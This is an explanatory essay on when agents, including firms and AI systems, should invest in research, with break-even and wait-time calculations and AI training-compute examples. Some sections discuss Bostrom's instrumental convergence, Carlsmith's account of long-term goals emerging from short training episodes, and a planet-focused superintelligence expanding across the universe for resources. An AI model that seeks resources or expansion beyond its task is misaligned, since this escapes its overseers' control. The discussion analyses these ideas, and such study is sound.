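# When research pays: how an agent's goals and time horizon decide whether it invests in new technology

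## What it means to invest in research rather than act with existing means

An agent with a goal, whether a person, a company, a government or an AI system, can often choose between working towards it now and first looking for a better method. An agent that starts now uses its existing means, which are the methods and equipment it can already use. It can instead make a research investment, which means spending time or resources now to find a better method that it can use only later. Economists study how firms make this choice when deciding how much to spend on research and development. The choice also matters in AI safety, because some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek better technology whatever they ultimately want.

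Suppose an agent has 100 days to make as many bricks as possible. By hand it makes 10 a day, for a total of 1,000. It could instead spend the first 20 days designing a press that makes 15 bricks a day. On day 20 it would have no bricks, when it could have made 200 by hand. From then on it would gain 5 bricks a day on handwork, catching up on day 60 and finishing with 1,200. If the agent had only 40 days, designing the press would be a mistake, because it would finish with 300 bricks instead of the 400 it could make by hand. An agent that needs only 150 bricks shouldn't design the press either, since it can finish by hand on day 15, before the press would be ready.

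The 20 days before the press runs are the research lag, the time between investing in research and first using the result. The payback period, the time until the gains from an investment equal what the agent put into it, is 60 days from the start of the work. Day 100 is the agent's horizon, after which outcomes no longer count for its goal. With these numbers, the press is worth building because the horizon falls after day 60. Real cases are harder to judge because the press may not work, a rival may copy it, and the agent may value bricks it gets this week more than bricks it gets in three months.

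### Bostrom's account of better technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that advanced agents would often have reason to look for better technology. This is part of a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will both get further if they stay in operation, keep their present goals, reason well and control plenty of resources. Bostrom added better technology to this list under the name "technological perfection", and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses the term for one of the instrumental goals that the AI literature identifies.

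At its simplest, technological perfection means seeking more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into outputs the agent values. The brick press fits this definition because it produces more bricks in the same number of working days. Bostrom's examples are a software agent that finds faster algorithms for its existing hardware, and a builder that finds engineering methods that need less energy and fewer or cheaper materials.

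Bostrom qualified the claim by noting that an agent has to weigh the benefits of a technology against the time and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it, and fit it together with whatever the agent already uses. The learning and fitting can reverse a decision. If the brickmaker needs another 15 days to master the press and rebuild its kiln, it has 65 days of pressing left and ends with 975 bricks, fewer than it would have made by hand.

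A technology's benefits and drawbacks also depend on whose goals are at stake. Bostrom's example is the Luddites, English handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient but threatened to make the weavers' skills worthless, so the weavers may have had good reasons to resist. Bostrom therefore held that whether a technology is better depends on a particular agent's final values and social setting.

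The thesis conflates the claim that a means would be useful with the claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue it. Critics including Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, deny that the second claim follows from the first.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an earlier version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that goal-seeking systems have "drives" to improve themselves and use resources efficiently unless someone explicitly counteracts those tendencies. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a system with more efficient algorithms performs better "forever". This benefit shrinks considerably if the system's goal has an end date.

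Bostrom also considered what he called a "singleton", a superintelligence that faces no significant opposition and can set global policy by itself. He thought such an agent would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it reshape the world, probably including self-replicating space probes and molecular manufacturing, because these would serve an extremely wide range of final goals.

In a footnote, Bostrom listed five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology. Development might require too many resources relative to the expected benefit, for example because the singleton has a very high discount rate, which strongly discourages investment. Its final values might require it to avoid a certain line of research. It might doubt its own stability and avoid inventions that could threaten it from within or make its collapse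 worse, as a world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels or make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce. Finally, it might still be bound by an earlier commitment not to develop the technology. Bostrom also noted that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

An agent may reject a particular technology, even one that costs nothing to develop, because its values forbid it, it fears instability or an earlier commitment rules it out. Lack of use and excessive cost are matters of degree, and they apply to ordinary firms and people as much as to a superintelligence. Bostrom put no numbers on them. Whether a discount rate counts as "very high" depends on how much the agent would gain from the technology and how long it would have to wait.

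### Discounting

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent gives less weight to later outcomes. The present value of a later gain or cost is its worth today, after discounting. Suppose a research project costs 50 today and brings a single gain of 100 in ten years. An agent with a discount rate of 5% a year divides the 100 by 1.05 ten times, which gives a present value of about 61. This is more than the project costs, so the agent should invest. An agent with a discount rate of 30% divides by 1.30 ten times and gets about 7, so it should not invest. The two agents may reach different decisions even if they agree about the technology, its cost and its chance of success.

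### Four meanings of "short-term"

People call an agent short-term for several largely unrelated reasons. Its goal may cover only what happens before some date, it may have a high discount rate, it may be unable to carry out long tasks, or, if it is an AI system, its developers may have trained it on short episodes. To predict whether the agent will invest in research, we need to know which of these is true.

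A short horizon and a high discount rate both count against slow research, but a large enough gain can overcome only the discount rate. Consider the same project, with its gain in year ten. To an agent with a nine-year horizon, the gain is worth nothing, whether it is 100 or a million. To an agent with an eleven-year horizon and no discounting, a gain of 100 is worth the full 100. An agent that discounts at 30% and has no horizon would turn down a gain of 100 but could accept 700, which has a present value of about 51, just enough to cover the cost.

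Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, makes the same separation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches some final state, and tasks that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards. When a task has a fixed end, the total reward is finite, so discounting is unnecessary, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. In an endless task, discounting keeps the total finite and makes the mathematics of learning easier to work with. Engineers may therefore choose a discount factor for convenience rather than to express a view about how much the future matters.

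The discount factor, γ (gamma), is the number by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. A yearly discount rate of 5% corresponds to a γ of about 0.95 per year. Researchers often convert γ into an "effective planning horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for the common setting of 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained systems to adjust another algorithm's settings while it ran, found that learning got worse as episodes grew longer than this horizon. The name is somewhat misleading because, unlike a true horizon, it doesn't exclude later rewards. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%, so a large reward beyond the effective horizon can still affect the agent's best choice.

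An agent may care about the distant future and still be unable to follow a plan for long enough to benefit from it. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on running a simulated business for 500 days, with the goal of maximising its cash balance. When the researchers shortened the test to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period, every model they evaluated still finished with less money than it started with. The shorter task required less long-term planning, so the length of the original task cannot fully explain the losses. The result comes from one simulation, but it is a reason for caution when inferring an agent's time horizon or discount rate from its behaviour. An AI agent that neglects a worthwhile research project, or spends money on one that cannot pay back in time, may just be managing poorly.

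Training on short episodes is the easiest of the four to confuse with having a short-term goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith defined an episode as the span of time beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without training directly penalising it. If developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the model could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals may lead to the same behaviour in training and earn the same reward. Carlsmith compared this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence events trillions of years away.

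Training does discourage a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. Training will penalise the model for this even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely. It would also penalise a model that spent the five minutes on research whose results arrived later. Short episodes therefore discourage slow research during training, but they don't guarantee that the finished model will be indifferent to it. Carlsmith's conceptual argument shows that a long-term goal can emerge from short episodes, but not how often one will.

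Developers can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith described a case that closely resembles an investment decision. Each day an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent, and the developers treat each day as a separate episode. Krueger and colleagues ran a test of this type on simple learning systems. Policy gradients, a standard training method, taught the agents to take the reward. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught them to pass it on, even though the algorithm ignores rewards from later episodes. In the results that Carlsmith reprinted, three agents learned to keep the reward and two passed it on almost 90% of the time. Whether the agents gave up reward for the next day depended on the details of training, even though an episode was defined as one day throughout.

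People measure a time horizon in days or years, but a model in training may keep track of simulated steps, words of text or mouse clicks. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks and keystrokes, which might take a few seconds or, if a user is slow to reply, several days. The unit matters for a research investment because some delays depend on how much thinking the agent gets done (its subjective time), while others, such as waiting for a crop to grow, depend on the calendar.

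### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments and mathematical models can show how, under given assumptions, an agent's best choice changes when research becomes cheaper, slower or riskier, or when a rival appears. Finding the actual costs and delays requires evidence, such as economists' estimates of the yearly return on past research and the number of years between spending and use. These estimates mostly describe projects that people thought worth funding, so they may be a poor guide to research that nobody has yet tried.

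Average returns also cannot show whether a short horizon causes an organisation to do less research, since firms with impatient managers may differ from other firms in many other ways. Natural experiments are more useful, because researchers can compare firms or products affected by an outside event, such as a new law, with similar ones that were not affected. Researchers can also survey managers about which projects they would give up to meet a near-term target, although people do not always do what they say they would.

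In a laboratory experiment, researchers can set the horizon, for example by telling people or language models how many rounds remain, and then observe whether they try unfamiliar options. This gives the cleanest comparison between long and short horizons. But the stakes are usually small, and trying an option the experimenter has prepared is much simpler than inventing one. The record of AI research so far involves systems more like those Bostrom and Omohundro had in mind. From it, we can learn how quickly such systems carry out research that people assign to them, but this is weaker evidence about when a system pursuing its own goal would choose to start research.

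## The break-even condition: research cost, size of the goal, delay and discounting

Suppose an agent pays F today for research that takes L years, and keeps using its existing method in the meantime. When the research ends, the new method saves it s a year until its horizon, H. The research pays if the present value of those savings is greater than F.

To find this value, start with a saving that begins at once and never ends. At a discount rate of r it is worth s/r today, so a saving of 20 a year at a rate of 5% is worth 400. If the agent has to wait L years for the savings to begin, their value shrinks by a factor of e^(−rL), where e is about 2.718. A five-year wait at 5% reduces the 400 to about 311. An agent with a horizon must also subtract the savings that would come after year H, which are worth s/r multiplied by e^(−rH). The condition is therefore:

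s × (e^(−rL) − e^(−rH)) / r > F

The formula applies only if the horizon H is later than L. Otherwise the agent never uses the new method and saves nothing. The formula also treats discounting as continuous, which keeps the algebra short. A continuous rate of 5% is almost the same as 5% a year, but a continuous rate of 20% is equivalent to about 22% a year.

An agent that doesn't discount can use a simpler version, s × (H − L) > F, which multiplies the yearly saving by the number of years the agent will receive it. The brick press fits this version if we count in days instead of years. The gain is 5 × (100 − 20), or 400 bricks, and the cost is 200.

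Suppose research costs 100, takes five years and then saves 20 a year. An agent with a discount rate of 5% and no end date should invest, because the savings are worth about 311 today. At a rate of 20% they are worth about 37, so the agent should keep its existing methods. An agent with a 5% rate but an eight-year horizon should also keep its existing methods, because it would get only three years of savings, worth about 43 today.

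Bostrom left open how high a discount rate must be before it removes the reason to develop a technology. For this project, with no end date, that rate is about 11%. At a rate of 5%, the agent needs a horizon of nearly 13 years to break even. Without discounting, the savings add up to 100 by year ten.

### What a larger goal can offset

Suppose the agent's goal becomes ten times larger, so the same invention saves it 200 a year. The research still costs 100 and takes five years.

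| Discount rate | Horizon | Value of saving 20 a year | Value of saving 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 311 | 3,115 |
| 20% | none | 37 | 368 |
| 5% | 8 years | 43 | 434 |
| 5% | 4 years | 0 | 0 |

The impatient agent in the second row and the agent with eight years now have a good reason to invest. The agent with four years still gets nothing from the research, because it finishes a year too late.

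A large enough goal can make the research worthwhile at any discount rate, though the effect of size diminishes as the goal grows. With no end date, the highest discount rate at which the research is worthwhile is about 11% for the original goal, 35% for a goal ten times larger and 68% for one a hundred times larger.

The annual savings an agent needs to break even rise without limit as its deadline approaches the end of the research. At a discount rate of 5%, an agent with a horizon of eight years needs savings of about 46 a year. With six years it needs about 132, and with five years and five weeks it needs about 1,340. At five years, when the research ends, no saving is large enough. An agent in this position can benefit only if it shortens the research or finds a use for partial results.

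### Why the cost of an idea doesn't grow with its use

Making the goal ten times larger changes the decision only because F stays at 100. A fixed cost is a reasonable assumption for ideas, though not for most things an agent buys, since ten times as many bricks need about ten times as much clay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that the use of information about production methods need not depend on how much the user produces. The benefit does depend on output, because the yearly saving from an invention that lowers unit cost is the reduction per unit multiplied by the number of units. An agent that makes 10 units a year and cuts their cost from 10 to 8 saves 20 a year, and one that makes 100 units saves 200.

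Arrow used this reasoning to compare a competitive industry with a monopoly. As a made-up example, suppose the number of units buyers want is 20 minus the price, and each unit costs 10 to make. Competing firms sell at cost, so they sell 10 units. An inventor who lowers the cost to 8 can charge them a royalty of 2 a unit and collect 20 a year. A monopolist using the old method sells 5 units at 15 each, for a profit of 25. With the new method, it does best by selling 6 units at 14 each, for a profit of 36. It gains only 11 a year from the same invention, partly because it makes fewer units and partly because it was already earning a profit with the old method. If the research costs 100 and takes five years, the gains then continue indefinitely, and both discount at 8%, the research is worthwhile for the inventor but not for the monopolist. The comparison assumes that the inventor can collect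 royalties on every unit the industry sells, which is often difficult.

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) bases a theory of economic growth on the idea that designs are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of a design doesn't limit anyone else's. Developing a design is therefore a fixed cost, paid once however often the design is used. In one of Romer's examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double its output, it needs a second factory and more workers, but it can use the same design. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would have tripled the storage it produced.

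Romer observed that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and that the skill is lost when the person dies. F should therefore include the cost of working out a new method, which stays the same as the goal grows, but not the cost of teaching it to workers, which grows with their number.

In Romer's model, larger markets lead to more research and faster growth, a prediction that economists have tested on drug development. Research needs skilled people as well as customers, so growth in the model also depends on the stock of human capital, meaning people's education and training. For this reason, Romer did not think a large population was enough by itself.

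### Training an AI model so that it is cheaper to run

Companies that develop language models make a similar choice. They pay to train a model once, then pay for computing every time someone uses it, which is called inference. Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each token takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter in training and about 2 at inference. A model with fewer parameters is therefore cheaper to run, but it needs more training text to match the quality of a larger one. Like research, longer training costs the developer more at the start and saves money on every later use, although it isn't invention in the usual sense.

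In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which estimate how to get the best model from a given amount of training computing. Developers drew a rule of thumb from them of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The laws left out the computing used for inference, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead could reduce the developer's total computing for training and inference by 17%, or 1.7 × 10^22 operations.

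These figures also give a rough break-even point. The smaller model saves about 12 billion operations per token, or 2.4 × 10^22 over 2 trillion tokens. Since the net saving is 1.7 × 10^22, the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10^22 operations. The savings would offset this after roughly 600 billion tokens. If a better model replaces this one before it has processed that many, the developer would have used less compute by training the larger model.

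The developer must choose the model's size before training, so it must also forecast demand. Sardana and colleagues found that the original Chinchilla recipe is close to the best choice when people will use the model for far fewer tokens than it trained on. They also found that counting operations can greatly understate the benefit of departing from the recipe, because hardware runs far less efficiently when a model writes text than when it trains. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, the Chinchilla recipe takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

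The researchers trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter to check whether small models keep improving with very long training. The models kept improving, but more slowly than scaling laws based on shorter training predict. The 17% estimate uses the original Chinchilla figures, so it may be somewhat too high.

The case for longer training gets stronger if a model makes several attempts at each question. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten independent tries, and on a fixed inference budget a model half the size can make twice as many tries. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included repeated attempts in the calculation and found that the best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla laws recommend and trained for much longer. They then trained some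 models of this kind and confirmed that these models did better on the same inference budget. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so it is most relevant where someone can easily check the answers.

Developers have moved in this direction. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models, which anyone can download, had grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. In Epoch AI's data, Chinchilla has 20 tokens per parameter, Meta's Llama 3-70B has 214, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has 484 per active parameter.

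Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum falls to about 0.58 times its previous value each year. For a fixed training budget, the number of tokens per parameter therefore roughly triples every year, which agrees with Epoch's figure. He considered the trend consistent with companies trying to make inference cheap. They may have had other motives, since smaller models are also faster and easier to run on limited hardware.

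Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applied the same logic to a developer's whole computing budget. As a rule of thumb, a developer that uses ten times more computing in training needs about ten times less at inference for the same performance. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could spend 10 on each instead, reducing its total from 101 to 20. If ten times more training allowed a hundred times less inference, the developer would minimise its total by putting two thirds of its computing into training. The calculation assumes that the developer knows future demand. It also ignores discounting and the falling price of computing, both of which favour spending later.

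Actual budgets can be far from even. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. These figures are an imperfect test of Epoch's rule, because some of the research was for models that customers had yet to use. Anthropic's revenue was also 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company growing that fast has reason to spend ahead of demand.

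### Failure, learning and reuse

The break-even formula assumes that the research will succeed. If it might fail, the agent should multiply the expected savings by the probability of success but still count F in full. In the example with a 5% discount rate and no end date, the research needs at least a 32% chance of success to break even on average. Arrow argued that a risky project is worth doing if its expected return exceeds the market rate, however widely the possible results vary. He also recognised that firms often cannot bear the risk. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, because gains from the successes offset losses from the failures. An agent that would be ruined by one failure has good reason to require a chance of success above the break-even level.

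Learning to use the invention adds cost and delay. Suppose the agent needs two more years to master the new method and must pay 60 for new equipment when the research succeeds. The savings now start in year seven. At 5% with no end date, they are worth about 282, or 235 after subtracting the present value of the equipment. The research is worth funding at a 50% chance of success but not at 40%. An agent with a six-year horizon would see the research succeed but gain nothing, because the savings would start after its deadline. It therefore has to compare its deadline with the date of the first useful result, not the date the research ends.

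Reusing an invention for several goals, by contrast, can make research worthwhile. Consider an agent with a discount rate of 20%, no end date and three separate goals, for each of which the invention would save 20 a year. The savings for a single goal are worth 37 today, too little to justify research that costs 100. Together they are worth 110, so the agent should invest. But if adapting the method costs 10 per goal in year five, the total falls to just over 99, and the agent should not invest.

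AI companies reuse research in this way, which makes it hard to say what one model cost to develop. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research computing budgets spent on final training runs for released models. It was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest paid for work such as experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. A developer that counts only the final training run could therefore underestimate F by a factor of four to ten. Charging all the other research to a single model would overestimate F, because the developer can use what it learned to build the next one.

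## When to wait or do research first, and when to start at once

The brickmaker in the earlier examples wanted to make as many bricks as possible before a deadline. With many other goals, the job has a fixed size and the agent wants to finish it as early as possible. Such an agent may finish sooner if it waits to start, because a faster method can more than make up for the delay. How long it should wait depends on how quickly methods improve and on who is improving them.

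### The wait calculation

If spacecraft keep getting faster, a crew that leaves for another star today may be overtaken by people who leave later in a better ship. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because a civilisation that always expects faster ships may keep delaying its first voyage. But he also found that, for a given rate of progress, one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

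Let T be the number of years the journey would take at today's speed, which is the distance divided by the speed. Suppose that speed grows at a continuous rate of g a year. A crew that waits t years before leaving will arrive, counting from today, after this many years:

t + T × e^(−gt)

Each year of waiting delays departure by a year and shortens the journey by a fraction g. If g is 1%, waiting another year saves about five years of travel when the journey takes 500 years, but only half a year when it takes 50. The delay equals the time saved when the journey takes 1/g years, or 100 years in this case. The crew should leave when the journey time falls to 1/g years, or immediately if it is already shorter.

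The best wait is therefore (1/g) × ln(gT), where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody can overtake a crew that leaves on this date, because every other departure date leads to a later arrival. If the destination is twice as far away, the best wait is only one doubling time longer, and the journey still takes 1/g years.

Kennedy's example was a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, he started from a speed of 150 kilometres a second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his conclusion that, with growth of about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years.

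These figures don't fit a speed that grows by 1.4% a year. At that rate, 1/g is about 72 years, and the crew should leave in about 370 years. A journey of 145 years implies that speed grows by only about 0.69% a year, doubling every century, which is the doubling time Centauri Dreams quotes from the paper. The 1.4% is the growth rate of available power, and speed grows about half as fast because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Kennedy (2013) included this relation in the formula and started from a ship ten times slower, which raised the wait to 967 years but left the voyage at 144 years.

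### A limit on speed

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated much faster progress. He compared a steam locomotive of 1804 (about 1 metre a second) with the Voyager 1 space probe in 2015 (about 17 kilometres a second). Between the two, speed doubled every 15 years on average, or grew by 4.72% a year, which makes 1/g about 21.6 years. At that rate, the best plan for a journey that takes 100 years at today's speed is to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now.

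Heller did not claim that this growth would continue, and there is reason to doubt that it will. No probe launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster.

A probe's speed cannot keep doubling as it approaches the speed of light, so Heller also calculated the best wait by assuming that kinetic energy grows exponentially instead. In his example, a probe can already travel at 4.3% of light speed, so it would take 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away. The light-speed limit shortens the best wait only slightly, from 33.1 years to 32.8, because the probe leaves at 19.6% of light speed, too slow for the limit to matter much. The limit has a larger effect on voyages to more distant stars.

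That departure speed is close to the 20% of light speed proposed by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes with laser-driven sails. Heller calculated that reaching 20% in 2040 would skip about 150 years of growth at the historical rate. The 1/g rule works only for smooth progress. An agent that expects a jump should also compare leaving now with leaving just after the jump.

### Buying computers and training AI models

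Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, applied the same reasoning to astronomers with a fixed budget for one computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so 1/g is 26 months. An astronomer should start at once if the calculation would take less than 26 months on today's computer. If it would take 41 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a better computer and run the calculation for 26 months, which finishes about three months sooner than starting at once.

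The case for waiting gets weaker when progress slows. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) says that easy computing improvements began to end around 2000, just after the astronomers wrote their paper. A later estimate for graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI models, puts the doubling time at about two and a half years. At that rate, the threshold is about 43 months, so the astronomer with the 41-month calculation should start immediately.

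That estimate comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They assumed a fixed deadline rather than a fixed amount of work, and asked when a developer should start training to get the most computing from its budget. The total computing is the quality of the hardware at the start multiplied by the time left. Starting later gives the developer better hardware but less time to use it, and the best run again lasts 1/g. Better training methods and growing budgets also favor starting later, which shortens the best run.

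| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of a training run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and training methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, training methods and budget | 6.5 months |

A developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't have to wait for a larger budget. With all three kinds of improvement, adding chips lengthens the best run from 6.5 to 10.2 months, according to a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. Renting chips shortens the best run, because a developer can wait until close to the deadline and then rent many more chips for a short time.

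In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) updated the figure for hardware and training methods to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times for the largest language models had been growing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's central estimate was that they would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

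The limit depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold. Combined with Epoch's figure for hardware, these estimates give a limit of seven to nine months.

Developers don't seem to choose their training times this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch, compared the model with data on 95 training runs. The longest run lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest of Epoch's limits. But developers were using chips on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing they got for their money. Shorter runs also didn't use better chips, which they would have if developers were delaying in order to buy them.

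In a later comment on that post, a member of Epoch wrote that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expected a limit of about a year to hold. So the 1/g rule may give a reasonable upper limit even though developers choose their training times for other reasons.

### Waiting for a safer launch

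Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered when to launch superintelligence if waiting makes it safer. Researchers can use the delay to reduce the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, but people continue to die of other causes in the meantime. He counted only the interests of people alive today and assumed that a successful launch would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

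A delay may be better than either choice. Bostrom found that the best delay is usually zero when the initial risk is low, and typically less than ten years when it is higher, unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He also found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch, because the risk soon falls far enough when progress is fast, and waiting achieves little when it is slow.

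In Kennedy's formula, too, the best wait rises and then falls as speed grows faster. For a journey that takes 100 years today, the best wait is zero if speed grows at 1% a year, about 37 years at 2.7%, and 23 years at 10%.

Bostrom also describes a simpler model by Binder, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional gain in safety exceeds the yearly risk of disaster from other causes. Suppose that risk is 1% and a launch today has an 80% chance of going well. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if it raises that chance to at least 80.8%.

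A higher discount rate can favour launching superintelligence either later or earlier. If superintelligence would lengthen life without making each year better, most of its benefit is far in the future, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate. A higher discount rate then favours launching later. If superintelligence would also make each year much better, people would start to benefit straight away, and a higher rate can favour launching earlier.

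The short delays depend heavily on counting only people who already exist. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, could justify very long delays if they reduced the risk of extinction. The model also assumes that safety research continues during the delay. Without that research, people would die waiting and the launch would be no safer.

### When the agent must do the research itself

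A crew waiting for a faster ship and an astronomer waiting for a cheaper computer both depend on other people to improve the technology. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 that a cheap home computer could later do in under two hours. The reader pointed out that waiting works only for people who aren't making the hardware. If every customer waited, manufacturers would lose the sales that pay for better computers.

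A late start can also depend on work that the same agent did earlier. A reply to *The Longest Training Run* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI repeatedly changed the system's design during training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have started with the better design, because it learned what to build during the first run.

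Suppose an agent has to do its own research. A job would take it T with existing means, and research lasting L would let it work k times faster. If it starts the job at once, it finishes after T. If it does the research first, it finishes after L + T/k. Research first is therefore quicker only if:

T > L × k / (k − 1)

A week of research that doubles the agent's speed saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take longer than two weeks. A two-week job takes two weeks either way, while a ten-week job takes six weeks with the research. By the same rule, the brick press saves time only on orders of more than 600 bricks, which would take 60 days to make by hand.

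Research that brings a small speed-up saves time only on long jobs. A week of research that makes work 10% faster saves time overall only if the job would otherwise take more than 11 weeks. If the same week makes work ten times faster, it saves time on any job longer than about eight days. No speed-up can save time on a job that would take less time than the research.

The same formula applies to waiting for others to improve the technology, with the length of the wait in place of L. In Gottbrath and colleagues' example, computer speed doubles in 18 months, so waiting that long saves time only on calculations that would take more than 36 months on today's computer. Shorter waits can save time on somewhat shorter calculations, but no wait saves time on one under 26 months. The astronomers can do something else while computers improve, but an agent that relies on its own research must do the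 work to get a faster method.

If the research might fail, the agent should divide the threshold job length by the probability of success. With a 50% chance that a week of research will double its speed, the job must take more than four weeks at the current speed for research to save time on average. Learning whether the research is likely to succeed is a separate reason to wait.

Research can also proceed in steps. The agent should stop once another week of research would shorten the remaining work by less than a week. Suppose a job would take 100 weeks and each week of research makes the agent another 10% faster. The agent should continue its research until the remaining work would take less than 11 weeks. It would do 24 weeks of research and finish the job about ten weeks later, for a total of about 34 weeks. The same rule applies if the improvements get smaller over time.

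These examples assume that research takes all of the agent's time. If the agent splits its time equally between the job and a week's worth of research, the faster method arrives after two weeks instead of one. If that method doubles the agent's speed, the research saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than three weeks. But some research mostly involves waiting, for example for a test to finish. If the agent can keep working with its existing method during the test, a speed-up helps with any job that would outlast the test. A crew that has already left for Barnard's Star cannot benefit from a faster ship in this way, because it cannot change ships during the trip.

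A deadline can even be a reason to do research. Suppose the agent with the 100-week job has a horizon of 50 weeks, and a half-finished job is worth nothing. It will fail if it starts at once, but can finish in 34 weeks if it does the research first. With a horizon of 30 weeks, it would fail either way.

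## Do bounded, local or short-lived goals reward new technology? The arguments

An agent with a large job and plenty of time has good reason to look for a faster method. The case is less clear for an agent whose goal is small, concerns only one place or expires soon. Bostrom argued that many agents of this kind would still want better technology and more resources. Several philosophers have since challenged this view.

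### One planet and 32 paperclips

Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could still use materials and energy from the rest of the universe, for example to run computers that find better ways to manage the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. To reach these resources, it would need to build only one self-replicating space probe, because that probe could build all the others. Bostrom concluded that the agent might keep expanding indefinitely, even if each new star system did the planet very little good.

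A goal about one place can still be very large if it covers a long time. Suppose the planet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction each year, and better defences would reduce this to 1 in 10,000. On average, the planet would last 10,000 years instead of 1,000. An agent that doesn't discount would value this future ten times as highly, but one that discounts at 5% a year would value it less than 2% more, because nearly all the extra years are too distant to matter much to it.

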